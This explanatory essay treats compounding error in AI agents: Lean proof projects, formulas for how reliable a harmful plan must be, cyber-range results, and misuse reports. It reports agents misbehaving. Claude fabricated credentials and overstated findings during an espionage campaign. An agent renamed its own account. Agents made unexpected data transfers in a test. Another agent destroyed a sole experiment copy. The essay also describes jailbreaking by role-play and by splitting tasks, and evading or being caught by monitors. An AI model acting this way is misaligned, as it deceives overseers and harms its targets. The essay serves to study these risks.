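In August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents worked for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and produced about six billion tokens. If every wrong token were fatal, the agents would have needed an error rate of about one in nine billion to have an even chance of finishing. They made plenty of errors, but Lean rejected the faulty proofs and the agents tried again.

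The checker wasn't enough by itself. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) that organizes a proof as a tree of linked statements. An agent can prove a statement by assuming the ones below it, which other agents can prove separately. The agents used the tree to choose what to work on next, so no agent had to remember the whole project.

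Lean checks proofs, but not whether a statement is worth proving. Nobody will ever prove a false statement, so it can stay in the tree for days while agents build on it. In the run described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents therefore reviewed each other's statements before starting work, and the timeline records several false ones that these reviews caught. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing through a case only in words. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that used the lemma.

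People at Anthropic wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics or Lean. They occasionally offered encouragement or commented on priorities, such as asking for one theorem to be finished soon. But the agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that mathematicians had already published, built on Lean's main library of proofs, adapted 106 files from earlier formalization projects, and used a platform that other people had built.

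In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced an even larger formalization, of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

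People seem to have done more here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, and the team published the initial blueprint they gave the agents. According to Huxiu's article *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the work was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

The agents also found a gap in the human proof. One step of the classification is the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and a 1986 proof of it relied on a false claim. Huxiu reports that the project repaired the gap with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two mathematicians who specialize in the classification. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true all along and only its proof was wrong. Mathematicians had relied on the faulty proof for forty years, and the classification survived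 because that proof could be replaced without changing the results that depended on it.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a bug that made Lean accept a bogus few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. It doesn't cast much doubt on Anthropic's proof, because Anthropic independently rechecked the whole tree after the run and used two external checkers, one of which confirmed that the theorem was the same as the one in Lean's library.

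### Steps without a cheap test

Mathematics is unusually well suited to outside checks. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and a machine can decide whether each step toward it is valid. Formal proof can help even when there is no human proof to follow. Anthropic reports that Claude often writes partial Lean proofs while working on new results, apparently to check its own guesses. But most work doesn't come with such a precise statement of the goal. The hotel-booking program had a test, but the test would have accepted a bad patch if it had used a different pair of dates.

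Voting doesn't need a test, but it needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Two good replies to a customer will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether answers are equivalent, but von Neumann's limit then applies. MAKER counts votes with ordinary code, which practically never miscounts. If a model does the judging and picks the wrong answer 1% of the time, the step fails at least 1% of the time, however many votes it has. Several judges could vote, as long as they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

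Voting has one advantage over rewinding, because the software can hold the vote before it carries out the action. This matters most for actions that an agent can't undo, such as when an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". If the model would make that choice only one time in ten, a vote among a few fresh calls would very likely have stopped it. If most of the calls would have proposed the same name change, the vote would have approved it, and the agent would have carried on with more apparent support.

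## How reliable each step must be for long-run harm

If a looped model's errors add up, an agent with terrible aims should fail before it does much damage. Yann LeCun has offered a similar reassurance, but he bases it on models' inability to plan, not on his formula. In a debate with Google researcher Adam Brown, The Decoder reports, he argued that language models pose no existential threat at present because they can't truly plan, and that the danger arises only if systems become autonomous. He had told Lex Fridman in 2024 that such models "certainly can't plan", according to excerpts in the forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. He also told Fridman that superintelligence won't arrive as a single event, that machines won't want to dominate anyone unless someone builds in that desire, and that good AI systems will police rogue ones.

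The condition about autonomy is less plausible now that agents finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. Some of LeCun's own statements also point the other way. He conceded to Fridman that language models "are not controllable", and said that a prompt unlike anything in training can make one produce complete nonsense. At Brown in 2026 he warned that agents might be dangerous if they can't foresee the results of their actions, and Brown University quotes him calling this "a very bad way to produce an action".

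The reassurance and the warning can both be true, because they concern different harms. Some harmful plans need a long chain of steps without a mistake that anyone notices. Others need only one success in many tries that each take little effort. Sometimes a person fixes the agent's mistakes, and some harm needs no plan. The per-step reliability an agent needs is very different in each case.

### The error rate that a long plan allows

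Take the case most favorable to the reassurance, where any error is fatal and the agent gets one attempt. For even odds, the formula H = ln(s) / ln(p) gives a maximum error rate of about

e ≈ 0.69 / n

for a plan of n steps. A 100-step plan needs an error rate of about 0.7% per step, a 1,000-step plan 0.07%, and a 10,000-step plan 0.007%, or one error in about 14,000 steps.

Here e counts only the errors that the agent can't repair. In the recovery example, the agent went wrong on 3% of the steps it began in a sound state, but it usually fixed the damage, so its rate of unrepairable errors was only about 0.26%. It would have an even chance of lasting about 270 steps, compared with 23 for an agent that failed at its first error.

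### What repeated attempts change

At e = 0.5%, a 1,000-step run succeeds with probability 0.995^1000, or 0.67%, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − P)^N. With P = 0.67%, this drops to one half after about 104 attempts. If the agent abandons each attempt at its first error, an attempt lasts about 200 steps on average. An even chance of at least one success then takes about 21,000 steps, which isn't much for software that can run all night.

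Repeated attempts help a very unreliable agent far less. With many attempts, the per-step error rate that gives even odds of at least one success is about ln(N / 0.69) / n, where N is the number of attempts and n is the number of steps, so it grows only with the logarithm of N. For a 1,000-step plan, this rate is 0.07% with one attempt, 0.5% with a hundred, and 1.4% with a million.

Failed attempts can also have consequences. Suppose each failure has a chance d of ending the whole campaign, because someone notices and shuts it down. Let S be the chance that the campaign ever succeeds. It succeeds on the current attempt with probability P. With probability (1 − P)(1 − d) the attempt fails unnoticed and the attacker is back where they started, so

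S = P + (1 − P)(1 − d)S

and therefore

S = P / (P + (1 − P)d)

With P = 0.67% and d = 5%, the campaign succeeds about 12% of the time. An attacker who loses everything on one failure in twenty can expect about twenty failures on average, far fewer than the roughly one hundred attempts needed for a 50% chance of success.

| Error rate per step | One 1,000-step attempt succeeds | Independent attempts for even odds | Eventual success if d = 5% |
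|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 2 | 92% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 14 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 0.67% | 104 | 12% |
| 1% | 0.004% | about 16,000 | 0.09% |

The chance in the last column rises from under one in a thousand to about even when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.3%. If error rates halved about every 131 days, the pace at which METR's time horizons have doubled, this drop would take less than eight months. Agents could therefore fail at a long harmful task almost every time for years, then start to succeed often after a few ordinary model releases.

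All of this assumes that attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that one target in ten has a weakness the agent can use, and that the agent succeeds on 6.7% of attempts against those targets and never against the others. The average success rate is still 0.67% per attempt, but 104 attempts on one randomly chosen target now have only about a 10% chance of producing a success, and a million attempts do no better. Spreading the 104 attempts over 104 different targets brings the chance of at least one success back to about 50%. But if the agent fails because of a false belief that it brings to every target, spreading the attempts doesn't help either. METR's repeated runs mostly succeeded or failed together, so shared causes are probably common.

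### Plans that allow no visible slip

An AI that had to hide from its overseers while it gathered money and computing power would have to make almost no revealing mistakes. Suppose the plan takes 100,000 actions and one revealing mistake ends it. To have an even chance of success, the AI could make such a mistake no more than once in about 144,000 actions on average.

The ability to repair errors helps an agent less in causing long-run harm than in ordinary work, because it can restore a file but can't undo an alert that a security team has already seen. Suppose an agent errs on 3% of its steps and fixes every error immediately. It would finish any ordinary task. If each error also has a 2% chance of alerting someone who shuts the agent down, it avoids shutdown for 1,000 steps 55% of the time and for 10,000 steps about 0.25% of the time.

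The best public evidence on long harmful tasks comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Mythos model also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

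If any failed step ended the run, those results on The Last Ones would mean error rates of about 1.6% and 3.7% per step. A step here is a whole stage of the attack and may take many commands, so these are not error rates per tool call. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since 6 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports a much stronger result than those, on a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every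 time. The median solve took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours.

Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model never fails, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that about one time in twenty. But even a 78% success rate implies very few unrecoverable errors for a task this long. At one action a minute, a median run would have more than 900 actions, and a 78% success rate would mean one unrecoverable error in about 3,700 actions. The pace is a guess, but a faster one would make the error rate per action even lower.

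A constant error rate per step is a poor explanation for the jump between model generations. On a 1,000-step task, raising the chance of success from 5% to 78% requires a twelvefold drop in the error rate. It seems more likely that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked some skill and got stuck every time than that it made twelve times as many random errors. AISI found that the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen models do in its ranges before.

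Better error repair probably contributed too. The security company Irregular tests models on complete attack scenarios, which include recovering from failures along the way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra on this test, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which would hinder a member of the public using the same models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

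For compounding error, the most important limitation is that nobody was defending the network, so an agent could make a mistake, back out and try something else without penalty. The range therefore tests whether a model can eventually find a way through, which is much easier than carrying out a plan that allows no visible mistakes. AISI has said that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and it plans to add active defenses. Until someone publishes results with defenders in place, the d in the formula is a guess.

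LeCun's remark about good AI systems policing bad ones amounts to a claim that detection will keep pace. That is a better reason for comfort than compounding error, because a good monitor can catch an agent that makes no technical mistakes. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of catching such an agent at each step, the agent gets through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. Whether defenders will have monitors that good is an empirical question. UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Sky News that the government hadn't expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, and said that the science of defense has to move quicker than the science of offense.

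### One success among many cheap attempts

Many harms need only a single success. A fraudster whose scam fails on 999 people and works on the thousandth has still made money. The average success rates that evaluators publish can therefore understate the risk from such attackers. GPT-5.5's success rate on The Last Ones was 3 in 10. If its attempts were independent, two would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and ten would give 97%.

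The attempts are also cheap. Constantin reports that the median Zero Energy solve by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model usage and the fastest about $50. At $168 each, the 104 attempts that gave a 50% chance of success in the earlier example would cost about $17,500, which a small criminal group could afford. In a defensive exercise by AISI, a model used under £150 in tokens to find a chain of five steps that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

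Cost matters less when each failure is more likely to end the campaign. If d, the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign, is 5%, an attacker needs a success rate of about 4.8% per attempt for an even chance of eventually succeeding, however much money they have. If d is 1%, they need about 1%. In a 1,000-step attack, they can therefore tolerate error rates of about 0.3% and 0.46% per step, compared with 0.07% if they get only one attempt. Criminals can usually move on after one victim catches them, so d should be lower for someone who attacks strangers at random than for someone who needs to get into one particular place.

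### Attacks with a person who repairs the errors

In a third arrangement, a person does the checking that the agent does badly. Suppose that in the 1,000-step task at e = 0.5%, a person reviews the work every 200 steps and has the agent redo any stretch that contains an error. Each stretch is free of errors 37% of the time, so the whole task takes about 14 reviews and 2,700 steps on average, compared with about 30,000 steps for an agent that starts over at every error. If a review takes ten minutes, the person works for a little over two hours. This makes the agent quite useful for a task it would almost never finish alone.

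The best-documented real case looks a lot like this. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

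The people made the decisions where a mistake would have had the worst consequences. They chose the targets, approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, authorized the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. In one sequence in the report, the agent worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings before approving the next stage. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

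Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. A false report of success is an especially bad error in an unsupervised loop because the transcript shows no failure and later steps build on the false result, whereas a person who tries the credential immediately finds that it doesn't work.

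PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes security specialists' skepticism about the 80–90% figure. Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed and volume of requests, and could see only what happened on its own service. Even if the figure is right, it measures the share of effort, which is a poor guide to how well the operation would have gone without people. The campaign might have achieved nothing if people had not spent those few minutes on each review.

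Having many targets also made up for unreliability. If an operation had only a 10% independent chance of getting into each of 30 organizations, it would get into at least one 96% of the time.

The operators got past Claude's training to refuse such work by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and having the scaffold split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. The system that solved the Towers of Hanoi one move at a time split its task to make each step reliable, but here splitting the task also hid its purpose from the model.

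The campaign ended because Anthropic detected its sustained activity and banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. So an AI provider can raise d even when the victims notice nothing. This protection doesn't extend to open-weight models, because anyone can run them on their own computers. AISI found in 2025 that these models lagged the leading ones by 6 to 10 months. It later measured narrower gaps, but cautions that open models may not match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

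Anthropic has since found much more misuse. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. According to CyberScoop, one was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, and the report concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If that is right, the person in the loop no longer has to be an expert, and many more people could fill the role. These reports include only operations Anthropic caught, so they don't show how many attackers failed because their agents went off course, or how many succeeded unnoticed.

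### Harm without a plan

An agent can also do damage by mistake. If each action has a chance h of causing serious damage, the chance of at least one such accident in n actions is 1 − (1 − h)^n, which rises with n. With h at one in 100,000, a 1,000-action run has about a 1% chance of an accident, so a company that starts 10,000 such runs should expect about a hundred accidents. An agent that recovers better from ordinary errors may have more accidents per run, because it keeps going for longer.

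LeCun told Fridman that engineers made jet engines safe by making them better, and that "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". This is roughly right for accidents caused by an agent, since one that rarely makes mistakes will rarely make disastrous ones. But if somebody gives the agent a harmful goal, halving its error rate makes the harm more likely.

An agent can accidentally destroy data even in a short run and without a bad goal. In Rahman and colleagues' audit, an agent destroyed the only copy of an experiment while clearing disk space to finish its task.

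AISI had its own incident in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unexpected and potentially harmful actions during a cyber evaluation, according to Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test*. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters to see their full abilities. On July 28, unusual data transfers from the research systems alerted its security team, which investigated and found that AI agents were involved. The agents were taking a hacking test, so this isn't a clean example of an accident, but the institute hadn't expected those actions.

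### Incoherent failures on long tasks

Should people expect AI failures to look more like these accidents or more like the pursuit of a bad goal? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. They ran models many times on the same task and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, so a model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. Variance is how much its behavior changes from one run to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. At 0, the model fails the same way every time, and at 1, its failures are entirely inconsistent.

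In one study, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models answered questions on science, general knowledge and AI safety, and attempted the software repairs in SWE-bench. Most questions had at least 30 samples. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

Longer tasks are usually harder, so difficulty might explain why incoherence rises with length. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared runs on the same question, splitting them at that question's median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This still doesn't show that length causes incoherence, because a run may get long when the model is failing to make progress. When they raised the amount of reasoning the models were allowed, incoherence fell slightly for every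 model except Sonnet 4. If extra length were the cause, incoherence should have risen.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehavior, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This supports the reassuring view for plans that need a long unbroken chain of steps, since an agent that behaves differently on every run will find it hard to stick to a secret plan for months.

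The same finding is worrying when attackers can try many times. Suppose an agent passes a software test with probability p. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and error is the squared distance from 1, the agent's average error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is therefore p. An agent that never passes the test has an incoherence of 0, and one that passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 90%. Across a whole suite, with every task weighted equally, incoherence is the chance that a fresh run would pass a test that an earlier run failed. An attacker with plenty of attempts should therefore much prefer an incoherent agent to one that is consistently wrong.

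A high incoherence score can also be a sign of a good agent, because the score is a ratio and can rise while the total error falls. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less coherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

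Averaging several answers reduces variance. With o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average this way, because it can't reset the world between attempts. This limit applies to a payment or a deleted file, but much less to an attacker who can move to another target or practice on a private copy of the software.

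Their tasks all had well-defined right answers, and they believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where it hasn't, they expect the wrong goal to account for most of the error in very capable models, as the other sources of error shrink. Their models also date from 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy each lasted hours, and all succeeded. When every run succeeds, the outcome has no variance left to measure, and what the agent does depends on the goal someone has given it.
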